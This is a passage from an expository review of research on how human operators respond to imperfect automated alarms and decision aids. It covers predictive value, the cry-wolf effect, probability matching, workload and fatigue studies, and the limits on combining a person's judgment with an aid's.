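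The PPV is 99/1,098, or 9%, and the NPV is 98,901/98,902, or 99.999%. The aid is excellent, with a d' of 4.65, twice that of the aids in Zuniga and colleagues' mining task. Most of its alerts are false because the event is absent from 999 of every 1,000 cases, and a false alarm in 1% of those cases produces about ten false alerts for every event.

An alert from this aid is still informative, because it raises the probability of an event from 0.1% to 9%. Silence changes the probability much less, since the operator could already be 99.9% sure that nothing was wrong. A broken device that never sounded would have an NPV of 99.9%, and its overall accuracy would also be 99.9%, compared with 99% for the working aid. Neither a high NPV nor high overall accuracy therefore shows that an alarm for a rare event works.

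In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that a low PPV is common even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds. In the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before half of the alerts were true. In a more extreme case from *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors*, a test that wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 uninfected donations would produce 1,390 false alarms a year, compared with about 3.7 true positives if there were one attack a year.

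Hospitals have the same problem with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that a widely used model has a PPV of 14.5% when each hospital stay counts once. When each prediction counts separately, the PPV is about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The lower figure is probably closer to what a clinician would experience if every high score produced an alert.

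### When to ignore an alert

An operator with no evidence of her own must decide from the PPV and how bad each error would be. With a PPV of 9%, she should act on an alert only if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. If an inspector considers the two errors equally bad, she should ignore every alert, which means letting through all the defects the aid has caught. A pilot for whom missed ice is 100 times as bad as unnecessary heat should apply heat at every alert, although ten out of eleven alerts will be false.

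An operator with evidence of her own can act on some alerts and ignore others. Suppose her d' is 2 and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, she should act only when her evidence is more than ten times as likely with a signal present as with noise alone. She would act on 44% of the true alerts and less than 2% of the false ones, dismissing about 95% of all alerts. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she should act on 98% of the true alerts and 56% of the false ones. She would still dismiss about 40% of all alerts, and almost all of those would be false.

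Often she can also check whether the alert is right. A check that settles the matter is worth making if it is less of a burden than the expected loss from her best choice without it. For the inspector, the expected loss from ignoring an alert is 9% of the harm from a miss, so even a fairly easy check may not be worthwhile. The pilot's best choice without checking is to apply heat, which is unnecessary 91% of the time. If a glance at her gauges could rule out ice, it would almost certainly be less of a burden than the heat she would waste on average. Ignoring an alert without looking is therefore hard to defend when misses are serious and checking is quick.

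### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is named after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stop coming when he calls. Researchers usually trace the idea to Breznitz's 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ adaptation to imperfect automation*, cite the book for the extreme case, in which operators who get very frequent false alarms refuse to respond.

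A milder form is delay. Getty and colleagues had participants do a tracking task while responding to warnings, with bonuses and penalties for accurate tracking and fast responses. Responses were fast when the PPV was high and mostly slow when it was low. In between, response times formed a fast cluster and a slow one, with few responses near the average. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) report in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that fast responses predominated at PPVs of .39 and above, and that the shift to slow ones came at .25. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs, so a slow response to a doubtful warning may mean that the participant was putting the tracking task first.

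*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured how often 138 students responded to alarms while doing a demanding manual task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, which is known as *probability matching*. About 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

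In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney describe the same tendency in choices that don't involve alarms. People spread their choices across the options in proportion to how often each one is rewarded, even though this lowers their total reward.

### What probability matching costs

If an operator can't tell true alerts from false ones, each additional response changes her expected loss by the same amount, so the best response rate is either 0% or 100%, unless the two are equally good. For example, if 1,000 alerts have a PPV of .10, 100 of them signal real events. An operator who matches her response rate to the PPV responds to 100 alerts at random. On average, she catches 10 events, misses 90 and makes 90 false alarms. The table gives the total loss, counting each false alarm as 1.

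| Cost of a miss | Never respond | Match (respond to 10%) | Always respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 180 | 900 |
| 9 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 4,590 | 900 |

Matching is never the single best policy. At a low PPV, an operator who matches responds to few alerts, which gives little protection when misses are serious. When the two errors are equally bad, the same operator makes nearly twice as many errors as one who ignores every alert. The loss is proportionally smaller at the PPVs that Bliss and colleagues used. With 25% or 75% true alarms, matching gives the right response 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the better all-or-none strategy. With 50% true alarms, every response rate gives the same accuracy.

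These figures hold only if the operator is guessing. An operator who could identify every true alert and responded only to those would also have a response rate equal to the PPV, but would make no errors. Researchers can therefore infer probability matching from a response rate only if they know that people could not tell true alerts from false ones.

### Four experiments on low predictive value

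Manzey and colleagues varied whether people could check the alarms. Their 256 participants supervised a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered chemicals by doing subtractions and decided whether to send each container of the finished product for rework or let it pass. A red light indicated a faulty container and a green light a sound one. Participants gained two points for each right decision about a container, lost two for each wrong one and earned 1.5 for each correct order.

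The alarm had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% in every group. Only the base rate differed, ranging from about 5% to about 82%, which gave the five groups PPVs of .1, .3, .5, .7 and .9 and NPVs of .98, .93, .86, .72 and .41. Participants practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw a table of the alarm's actual hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

The alarm was unreliable and went off often, as in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Even at the lowest base rate, it sounded for about 42 of every 100 containers.

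In the first experiment, 56 students had only the light to go on and could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second block, they responded to about 16% of the alarms when the PPV was .1 and to almost all of them when it was .7 or .9. At the three lower PPVs, individual students responded very differently from one another, although their average response rates resembled probability matching.

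| PPV | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Responded to some | Responded to at least 90% | Mean response rate of those who responded to some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| .3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| .5 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |

(The counts for each group follow from the group sizes and the statistical tests, and they add up to the totals that the researchers report.)

When the PPV was .5 or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored nearly all alarms and another 16 responded to some of them. Those who responded to some generally did so more often than they would have by matching their response rate to the PPV. At a PPV of .3, responding to 47% of the alarms gives the right decision only 51% of the time, compared with 70% for ignoring them all. At a PPV of .5, responding to some alarms did not reduce accuracy, but each response took time that the student could have spent on orders.

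People may respond too often because they misjudge how often the alarm is right. Wiczorek and Manzey found that participants overestimated a PPV of .1 and underestimated PPVs of .7 and .9. The participants' number, ages and pay match those in this experiment, so they are apparently the same 56 people. But they gave these estimates before seeing the true PPVs, and many still responded to some alarms afterwards. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether and settled on a compromise.

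In the second experiment, 80 students could open a menu to see a heat image that always showed whether the container was faulty. The check took eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their orders. The researchers expected the students to check most when the PPV was .5 and to ignore most alarms when it was .1.

Instead, checking was the most common response at every PPV from .1 to .7, and nobody ignored 90% of the alarms. At a PPV of .9, students most often sent the container for rework without checking. As a result, decisions after alarms were, oddly, most accurate at the lowest PPV, with 98% correct at .1 and 87% at .9.

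A student who ignored an alarm at a PPV of .1 ran the same 10% risk of error as one who obeyed an alarm at a PPV of .9, and both errors carried the same penalty. Yet the students accepted the risk of unnecessary rework but not the risk of a miss. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story may have made misses seem worse, or that people may mind errors less when they come from following an aid than from ignoring it.

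The researchers call the behaviour at low PPVs "over-checking", and the points support this only for the lowest PPV. At .1, the checks raised accuracy from the 90% that ignoring every alarm would give to 98%, which is worth about 13 points per block. Students with PPVs of .5 or less also sent about 14 fewer orders per block than the same groups in the first experiment, a loss of about 21 points. At .3, however, accuracy rose from 70% to 95%, worth about 47 points, so checking clearly paid. (This is a rough comparison, because the loss of orders is an average over three groups and includes time spent checking green lights.)

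In the third experiment, the 60 students had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less than the students in the second experiment, but the pattern across the five PPVs was much the same. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of the alarms. The extra effort reduced checking of green lights more clearly than checking of alarms.

The 60 students in the fourth experiment could make the eight-second check, but they also had a third task, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in sequence. At a PPV of .1 they ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 students at that level ignored more than 90%. At .7 they mostly complied without checking. Checking remained the main response only at .3 and .5. The cry-wolf effect returned even though people could still check whether each alarm was true.

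These comparisons are between separate experiments, so differences between the samples could explain some of the change. But the third task had a large effect, and that effect varied sensibly with the PPV, since students gave up checking mainly where checking gained them least.

Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In their second experiment, students whose alarms were 90% false checked almost none of the green lights, which were right 98% of the time. When the NPV fell to .93, they checked about 40%. Wiczorek and colleagues, by contrast, found that a lower PPV reduced reliance when the NPV stayed the same. In Manzey and colleagues' study, the NPV rose as the PPV fell, which could have hidden a modest effect of false alarms, and the researchers say they did not design the experiments to detect one. Still, the result suggests that people can disbelieve an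 alarm when it sounds and still trust it when it stays silent.

Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm when they cannot check whether it is correct and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Airlines usually require pilots to follow instructions from the system that warns of collisions with other aircraft.

### Air traffic control

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect by analysing radar tracks around 495 real alerts that warned controllers of aircraft coming too close to each other. Overall, 45% were false, with a range of 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route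 Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper on 497 alerts at five facilities, reports the same conclusion.

Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. They could see the traffic for themselves, much like the students who could check, and those students rarely ignored alarms either. More than half of the alerts were true. The study is good evidence that skilled people can selectively ignore false alerts, but it doesn't show what they would do if nearly every alert were false.

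*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months, about one a day. Experts judged 313 of them false. If the other two were real conflicts, a controller there could go months without a true alert.

### Warnings on the road

PPV alone may not predict compliance, because people also care why an alarm was wrong. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, compared two kinds of unwanted collision warning in a driving simulator. False alarms were random, with no reason the driver could see. Unnecessary alarms came with a visible event, such as a car parking, that required no response from the driver.

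Each of the 64 drivers had an accurate system, one that gave false alarms, one that gave unnecessary alarms, or no system. In both imperfect systems, only 5 of the 17 warnings accompanied a critical event, so the PPV was .29. False alarms reduced trust and compliance, while unnecessary alarms fostered both in later events. A driver can at least learn from an unnecessary alarm that the system detects cars and what triggers it. The PPV therefore also depends on how the signal is defined. The warning about the parking car is a false alarm if the signal is "a hazard that requires braking", but a hit if the signal is "a vehicle moving into the road ahead".

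Lees and Lee note that warnings were far more frequent in their simulator than on the road. In a field test covering 49,000 miles, drivers got about one warning and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. The 66 drivers therefore got about seven warnings each, which is little experience for learning a PPV.

In the laboratory study *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) first showed 46 drivers real dashcam videos that all contained a hazard and asked which side it was on. In the block with warnings, beeps accompanied 80% of the hazards. The beeps helped even when they were mistimed, including when they came a tenth of a second late, and the earliest ones sped up responses by about 400 milliseconds.

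In a second experiment, half of the videos had no hazard, and 48 other drivers had to report whether there was one. 80% of the beeps were true for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. The 50% beeps carried no information, so ignoring them was sensible, but the 80% beeps could have helped.

Song and Wolfe think false alarms are one likely reason, but the proportion of videos with a hazard changed at the same time. In the first experiment, drivers knew that a hazard was coming and needed only to know when. Drivers in the second were about 93% accurate, which left little room for improvement. The study therefore can't show that false alarms alone were responsible, but it does show that a warning can lose its value at a PPV as high as .8 when people are already good at the task.

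### Hospital alarms

Intensive-care monitors may be the most familiar example of alarms that are mostly wrong. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that 72% to 99% of monitor alarms were non-actionable or clinically irrelevant in earlier studies, and up to 94% in more recent ones. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of alarms are actionable. Under the international standard it cites, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. An alarm can therefore be non-actionable even when the monitor has measured correctly, for example if a patient's heart rate briefly crosses the limit and then recovers.

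*Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* reports a survey of intensive-care units in São Paulo in which 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. These figures are based on opinions about behaviour and don't show how many true alarms went unanswered.

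*Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports observations of nurses on a children's ward who turned alarms off or moved the limits so far that the monitors seldom beeped. This is more serious than ignoring single alerts, because the nurses then have no alarm to respond to when a child gets worse, and a colleague who doesn't know about the change may still rely on the silence.

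Prescribing software records how clinicians respond to each alert. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. The review treats this as a loss of safety, but the override rate alone can't show that, because a clinician who judges every warning correctly will still override 90% of them if nine in ten are irrelevant.

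The same review describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept it. Even if the new version kept every significant alert, about two thirds of the remaining alerts would still be insignificant.

*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* provides better evidence that false alarms reduce an aid's value. It studied about 3,000 patients having colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for growths. The doctors used one of two AI systems that mark suspicious spots, or neither. Both systems detected every lesion when tested alone, but only the one with fewer false positives significantly increased the number of patients in whom doctors found growths. Doctors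 may have paid less attention to the other system's marks, although the systems could also differ in ways besides their false positives.

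## Workload, fatigue and self-confidence

Most of the experiments so far changed the aid and recorded how people adapted. But operators can also become busy, tired or unsure of their own judgment, and any of these might alter their compliance or reliance while the alarm's PPV and NPV stay the same.

Changes in an operator's workload, fatigue or self-confidence offer another way to test whether compliance and reliance are separate. People given a less accurate aid may treat its alerts and its silences differently simply because they have noticed which are wrong more often. If only the operator's state changes, a change in just one of the two responses must have another cause.

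The contingent criterion model gives no reason to expect fatigue to affect compliance and reliance differently. If fatigue halved a pilot's d' (her ability to distinguish icing from safe conditions), she should shift her criterion twice as far after both alerts and silence. If fatigue made her more afraid of missing ice, neither shift should change, provided that researchers measure both from her unaided criterion when she is tired.

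### Too much to do

McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011), in *Understanding the Effect of Workload on Automation Use*, studied younger and older adults who used an imperfect automated system under different levels of workload. High workload made the younger adults comply more but did not change their reliance. It did not change compliance or reliance among the older adults.

The younger adults' results look like evidence for two separate responses, but a single tendency to check less when busy could also produce them. An operator who stops checking alerts before acting on them will comply more. If she already hardly checked during silence, her reliance can't rise much. A workload effect that raised compliance and lowered reliance in the same people would be harder to explain this way.

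People who check alarms less don't always comply with them more. When Manzey and colleagues gave participants a third task, the participants mostly ignored alarms with a PPV of .1 and mostly obeyed alarms with a PPV of .7.

*Mental effort in binary categorization aided by binary cues* (Botzer, Meyer and Parmet, 2013) reports two experiments that varied how much effort the judgment itself took. Participants used the arrangement of lighter and darker areas to decide whether items on a screen were intact or faulty. Some saw high-contrast items, and others saw low-contrast items, which took more effort to judge. In half of the blocks, participants also got a cue of medium or high validity.

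People responded more strongly to the more valid cues, but the effort that the task required did not affect how strongly they responded. On a standard workload questionnaire, they reported putting in less effort with the highly valid cues, but about as much with medium-validity cues as with none.

This is consistent with McBride and colleagues, because a difficult judgment and a heavy workload are different demands. A person with a dim image and nothing else to do can simply keep looking. If other work is waiting, each extra look takes time from that work, so acting on the cue becomes more attractive.

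If low contrast made participants less accurate, they should have shifted their criteria further in response to the cues, and an unchanged shift would mean that they underused the cues more when the task was hard. If the shift is measured in log beta, however, an unchanged shift would be correct.

Botzer and colleagues recommend adding cues to workplaces because cues reduce effort without necessarily making people depend on them too much, but their participants had only one task. In *Effects of cues in a binary categorization task on dual-task performance*, participants did simulated quality control and a tracking task at the same time, and reported that cues did not reduce their effort. The researchers conclude that cues can lower overall mental workload without making people work less hard. One possible reason is that people spend the time they save on their other task.

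Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, observed 17 US Army aviators who managed four tasks at once in a simulator. When an aviator's performance on a task fell below a set level, a prompt offered to hand that task to the automation. The aviators were more likely to accept when they felt busier. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't.

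This resembles the result for McBride and colleagues' younger adults, but accepting help with a task is not quite compliance as defined here, because the prompt did not signal that an event had occurred. The evidence is also correlational. The researchers did vary the order of easy and hard periods, which had no detectable effect on how much the aviators used the automation, but this was a weak test of workload because both orders mixed easy and hard periods.

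### Trust against self-confidence

An operator's confidence in her own ability might matter as much as her trust in the aid. According to the "confidence vs. trust" hypothesis, she uses the aid when her trust in it exceeds her self-confidence, and otherwise does the task by hand.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* tested this by giving students an aid that was either better than they were (d' of 2.6) or worse (d' of 1.05). The students averaged about 1.8 on their own. During the recorded blocks, half of the students with each aid learned after every decision whether they had been right. All the students rated their confidence after the unaided block and their trust after practising with the aid, both on five-point scales.

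Confidence averaged 3.48, while trust averaged 3.35 for the strong aid and 2.53 for the weak one. The hypothesis therefore predicts that students would ignore the weak aid, but they still moved their criteria in the direction of its cues. Nor did the students' confidence correlate with their compliance, their reliance or the accuracy of their aided decisions. (Comparing the two ratings is shaky anyway, because a 3 for confidence in one's decisions need not mean the same as a 3 for trust in a machine.)

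Students who were worse than their aid complied with it and relied on it more. But the strong aid was also right more often, so anyone using it should shift their responses further toward its advice, whatever their ability. Testing whether people take their own skill into account would require comparing better and worse students who used the same aid, but the study reports only the comparison between groups.

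Trust after practice correlated with later reliance (r = .31) but not significantly with compliance. This contrast could come largely from the use of two aids, so it may not show that people need to trust an aid to accept its silence but not to act on its alerts. The analysis appears to cover all 80 students, and those with the strong aid both trusted it more and relied on it more. Judging from the reported means and standard deviations, this difference between the groups would produce a correlation of about .25 between trust and reliance and .19 between trust and compliance, even if trust had no influence among students using the same aid. With 80 people, a correlation must reach about .22 to be statistically significant, so only the correlation with reliance would be significant.

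The evidence for an effect of feedback is stronger, because the researchers assigned it at random. Feedback increased both compliance and reliance. With the strong aid, it raised the d' of the students' final decisions from 2.0 to 2.5, but with the weak aid it made no difference to accuracy. Feedback did not change trust ratings, and students who received it were more confident after the aided block. The confidence rating is hard to interpret, because students may have been rating themselves and the aid together.

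The researchers had expected feedback to work by raising trust or reducing overconfidence. They now suspect that students treated the aid as a teammate, and so felt obliged both to take some of its advice and to contribute something themselves, however good or bad the aid was. They compare this with research on advice between people, in which experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice, and even novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they received. The explanation fits both the overuse of the weak aid and the underuse of the strong one, but the experiment did not test it.

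### A night without sleep

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied fatigue using data from 36 military personnel who searched sonar images of the ocean floor for possible threats, a job they were trained for. An automatic system drew a dashed circle around objects that might be targets, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. They also marked the objects they found and rated their confidence in each one from 1 to 5.

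Everyone stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., shortly after midnight and 7 a.m. the next day. Each person worked without the circles in one of the first two sessions and with them in the other three. Average sleepiness rose from about 4 on a nine-point scale in the first two sessions to 8 in the last. The table gives the results for the sessions with circles.

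| Measure | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Correct circles accepted | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| False circles accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Time taken | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
| How well confidence separated right calls from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Confidence in false alarms (1–5) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
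| Trust in the system (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Participants found as many targets when exhausted as when rested, and they finished sooner. Their use of the circles also hardly changed. Treating the acceptance rates for correct and false circles as hit and false-alarm rates gives a criterion between −0.06 and −0.08 in all three columns.

Participants did get worse at judging their own performance. Their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same, but by the last session they were more confident in their false alarms. In real missions, the navy uses such ratings to help decide what to send to confirm or neutralize a suspected threat. A tired operator might therefore find the same objects as a rested one but give commanders a poorer idea of which reports to doubt.

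Trust in the system also fell, yet participants did not reject more of its circles. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators' trust ratings did not predict how much they used the automation. Neither result fits the idea that people decide whether to use an aid based on how much they trust it, although a sample of 17 aviators could easily miss a modest relationship.

The main weakness of the sonar experiment is that nobody worked without the circles while tired, so the stable performance is not evidence that the circles protected people from fatigue. Smith and colleagues credit the participants' expertise instead, partly because an earlier study of theirs found that performance held up during sleep loss without circles. Even in rested participants, the circles did not improve detection.

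The missing sessions also leave the effect on compliance unknown. If fatigue made people more reluctant to mark objects when they worked alone, their unaided criterion would have risen, and an unchanged criterion after a circle would mean that compliance had increased. Because of the order of the sessions, participants also became more practised as they became more tired. Practice may have hidden some decline in their searching, and trust may have fallen because they had seen more false circles.

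The experiment shows even less about reliance. The researchers scored how participants responded to circles but did not report separately on targets the system had not circled. There can't have been many of these, because each session contained only five main targets and the system circled a high proportion of them.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* examined whether people resolved conflicts that automation had missed. They were 1.75 times less likely to resolve such a conflict for each unit their workload rose above their own average, and 1.40 times less likely for each unit their fatigue did.

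These failures could mean that busy or tired people relied more on the automation, or that they looked as often as before but noticed less. The trust ratings favour the second explanation, or at least don't support the first. When people trusted the automation more than usual, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict it had missed. If trust had made them stop looking, they should have been less likely to resolve it.

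### Predicting how a busy or tired operator will respond

A designer can expect a busy operator to check fewer alerts, but needs to know the PPV to guess what she will do instead. She will probably act on alerts without checking if most are true, and may ignore them if nearly all are false. A plan that depends on her checking each doubtful alert could work in a quiet control room and fail in a crisis, so the designer should test it at the workload she will face. The test should also use people of the operators' age, because the findings of McBride and colleagues suggest that a trial with students might predict a rise in compliance that older staff would not show.

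*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that people under high workload may stop tracking an aid's performance and fall back on what they already believe about it. The experiment involved only one task, so it did not test this. If the suggestion is right, an operator whose alarm threshold is changed during a busy shift might keep responding as if the threshold had not changed.

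The best-supported prediction about a tired operator is that she will be more confident in some of her wrong calls. A procedure that sends only low-confidence calls for a second opinion would therefore catch fewer of her errors late at night. Night-shift operators who say in a survey that they trust the alarm less may still respond to just as many alerts.

A designer cannot predict from any of these studies how much fatigue will change compliance or reliance. To measure that, researchers would need to test people both rested and tired, with and without the aid. The aid would also have to miss enough events to estimate people's response criterion when it stays silent. That would take more than one night per person, and Smith and colleagues could not keep their specialists for a second night.

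## How far person and alarm together fall short of the best combination

An operator and an aid can do better together than either does alone, as long as they don't always fail on the same cases. *Combined sensitivity*, the d' of the final decisions, measures how well they do together, and its upper limit depends on the d' of each. In experiments, combined sensitivity usually falls below that limit, often so far that the aid alone would have done better.

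### The upper limit

The limit is highest when the aid reports how strong its evidence is, instead of only sounding or staying silent. Suppose the operator and the aid each observe a number with a standard deviation of 1, and a signal raises her number by d'operator on average and the aid's by d'aid. The best way to combine the numbers is to multiply each by its own d' and add the results. A signal then raises the total by d'operator² + d'aid². If their errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the same quantity, and dividing one by the other gives

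combined d' = √(d'operator² + d'aid²)

A yes-or-no aid hides whether its evidence barely crossed the threshold or went far past it, so the limit is lower. Meyer and Kuchar calculated it by trying different thresholds for the aid. For each one, they gave the operator her two optimal criteria and worked out the combined d', then kept the threshold that gave the highest value. This formula fits their results closely:

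combined d' ≈ √(d'operator² + d'aid² − 0.3 × d'operator × d'aid)

| Operator's d' | Aid's d' | Limit with a yes-or-no aid | Same, from the formula | Limit with graded evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 2.24 |

The formula fails for very poor aids. If the aid's d' is less than 0.3 times the operator's, the formula gives a combined d' below her own. She could always ignore the aid, so the best combination can't be worse than she is alone. The formula also treats the two detectors alike, which isn't quite right. An aid half as good as the operator adds 8% to her d', but an operator half as good as the aid adds only 3% to the aid's, because the aid's yes-or-no format then discards part of the better evidence.

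Combining an operator with an aid helps most when the two are equally good at detecting signals. For example, if signals occur on half of the trials and misses and false alarms are equally bad, an operator and an aid that each have a d' of 1 are right 69% of the time alone and can be right 74% of the time together.

Combining the operator's judgment with the aid's gains almost nothing when one is much better than the other. An aid with a d' of 2 and a neutral threshold gets about 841 of 1,000 cases right by itself. An ideal operator with a d' of 1 would overrule it only when her own evidence was more than five times as likely under the opposite answer as under the aid's. She would correct about 19 of the aid's errors but overturn about 13 of its correct answers, so she would have to examine all 1,000 cases to get six or seven more right.

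### The cost of the wrong weight

The operator gets even these gains only if she gives the aid the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar varied the gap between her two log-betas as a proportion of the optimal gap. They call this proportion trust, though it describes only her behavior. The table shows their method applied to an operator with a d' of 1 and three aids with neutral thresholds.

| Aid's d' | Operator ignores the aid | Half the best weight | Best weight | Four times the best weight | Operator always obeys |
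|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.74 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

When an operator and her aid are equally good, their combined result is at least as good as either alone, whatever weight she gives the aid. When one is much better than the other, combining them can improve the result only slightly, but weighting them badly can make it much worse. With the best aid in the table, even an operator who gives it the proper weight raises d' by less than 0.01 over the aid alone, while one who gives it half that weight lowers d' by 0.26.

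Giving people an aid can make them less accurate. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports an experiment with an automated target recognition system. Participants were right 84% of the time in their second block without the aid, and 81% and 82% of the time with two versions of it. The drop in sensitivity (d') was statistically significant for one version. Participants had been right only 70% of the time in their first unaided block, so a researcher who used that block alone as the baseline would have concluded that the aid helped.

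### Seven ways to combine two answers

A designer needs to know how well a person and an alarm will perform together, as well as the limit on how well they could. Bartlett and McCarley tried to find this out by comparing people's results with those of seven strategies, from the ideal one to tossing a coin.

Their participants imagined that they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral. Each sample was an image of random blue and orange dots, with an average of 52% in one colour, and participants had to say which colour was dominant. The cover story described the aid as a chemical test that was right 93% of the time. Its evidence was actually drawn at random from two bell curves three standard deviations apart, so its errors were unrelated to how the images looked. It was therefore safe to assume that operator and aid erred independently, which is doubtful for most real alarms.

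In the first experiment, the aid gave its answer along with a number showing how strong its evidence was. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, in an order that varied between people, and learned after every image whether the answer was right. With orange counted as the signal, the 36 people in the analysis had an average hit rate of 82% and an average false-alarm rate of 14% when working alone. With the aid, these rates were 90% and 10%. They correspond to a d' of about 2.0 alone and 2.6 with the aid. The aid's own d' was 3, and the ideal combination of person and aid would have reached 3.6.

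The table's combined d' and percentage correct come from applying each strategy to those average rates. H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates. The last column shows how far each strategy's predicted d' exceeded the observed d' in the pooled data from the researchers' three experiments.

| Strategy | How the final answer comes about | Combined d' | Correct | Predicted minus observed d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
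| Optimal weighting | Add the two evidence values, each multiplied by its own d' | 3.6 | 96% | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Add them with equal weights: d' = (d'operator + d'aid)/√2 | 3.5 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Use the best criterion for each of the aid's two answers | 3.3 | 95% | 0.69 |
| No/no | Say no only if both say no: H = 1 − (1 − Hoperator)(1 − Haid), and likewise for F | 3.1 | 90% | 0.46 |
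| Best decides | Use the answer of whichever has the higher d' | 3.0 | 93% | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | If they disagree, side with the aid 93% of the time: H = 0.93 × Haid + 0.07 × Hoperator, and likewise for F | 2.9 | 93% | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | If they disagree, toss a coin: H = (Haid + Hoperator)/2, and likewise for F | 2.4 | 89% | −0.27 |

The participants did worse than five of the seven strategies and better than the coin flip. Their performance was closest to that of probability matching. (Their d' based on the average rates, 2.6, looks nearer to the coin flip's 2.4, but the researchers calculated d' for each person before averaging, which gives somewhat different figures.) The participants made about ten errors in 100 aided trials, while someone who copied the aid without looking at the images would have made about seven.

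A strategy can have a higher d' than the aid and still be right less often. This happens with the no/no strategy because its answer is yes whenever either the person's or the aid's is yes, which produces false alarms on about 20% of the trials without a signal. The yes/yes strategy, in which the answer is yes only when both are, has the same problem with misses.

Uniform weighting does almost as well as optimal weighting, so people could have come close to the ideal just by using the aid's numbers, without knowing exactly how much better the aid was.

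### The numbers that people ignored

Participants apparently didn't use the numbers that came with the aid's answer. The aid raised d' by 0.48 in the first experiment and by 0.55 in the second, where it gave only its answer. In the third, which brought the numbers back and also gave participants five points for each right answer and took away five for each wrong one, the aid raised d' by 0.58. None of the differences between these gains was large enough to be credible.

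Given the bell curves that the researchers used, an answer from the aid with a strength of 0.2 is right about 65% of the time, and one with a strength of 2.14 is almost certainly right. Only 14% of the aid's answers had a strength below 0.5, but they included about two thirds of its errors. Bartlett and McCarley suggest following the aid when its number is high and otherwise using your own judgment. With a cutoff of 0.5, an average participant who used this rule would have been right about 95% of the time instead of 90%. Nobody told the participants what cutoff to use, but they could have learned one from the feedback they got after every trial.

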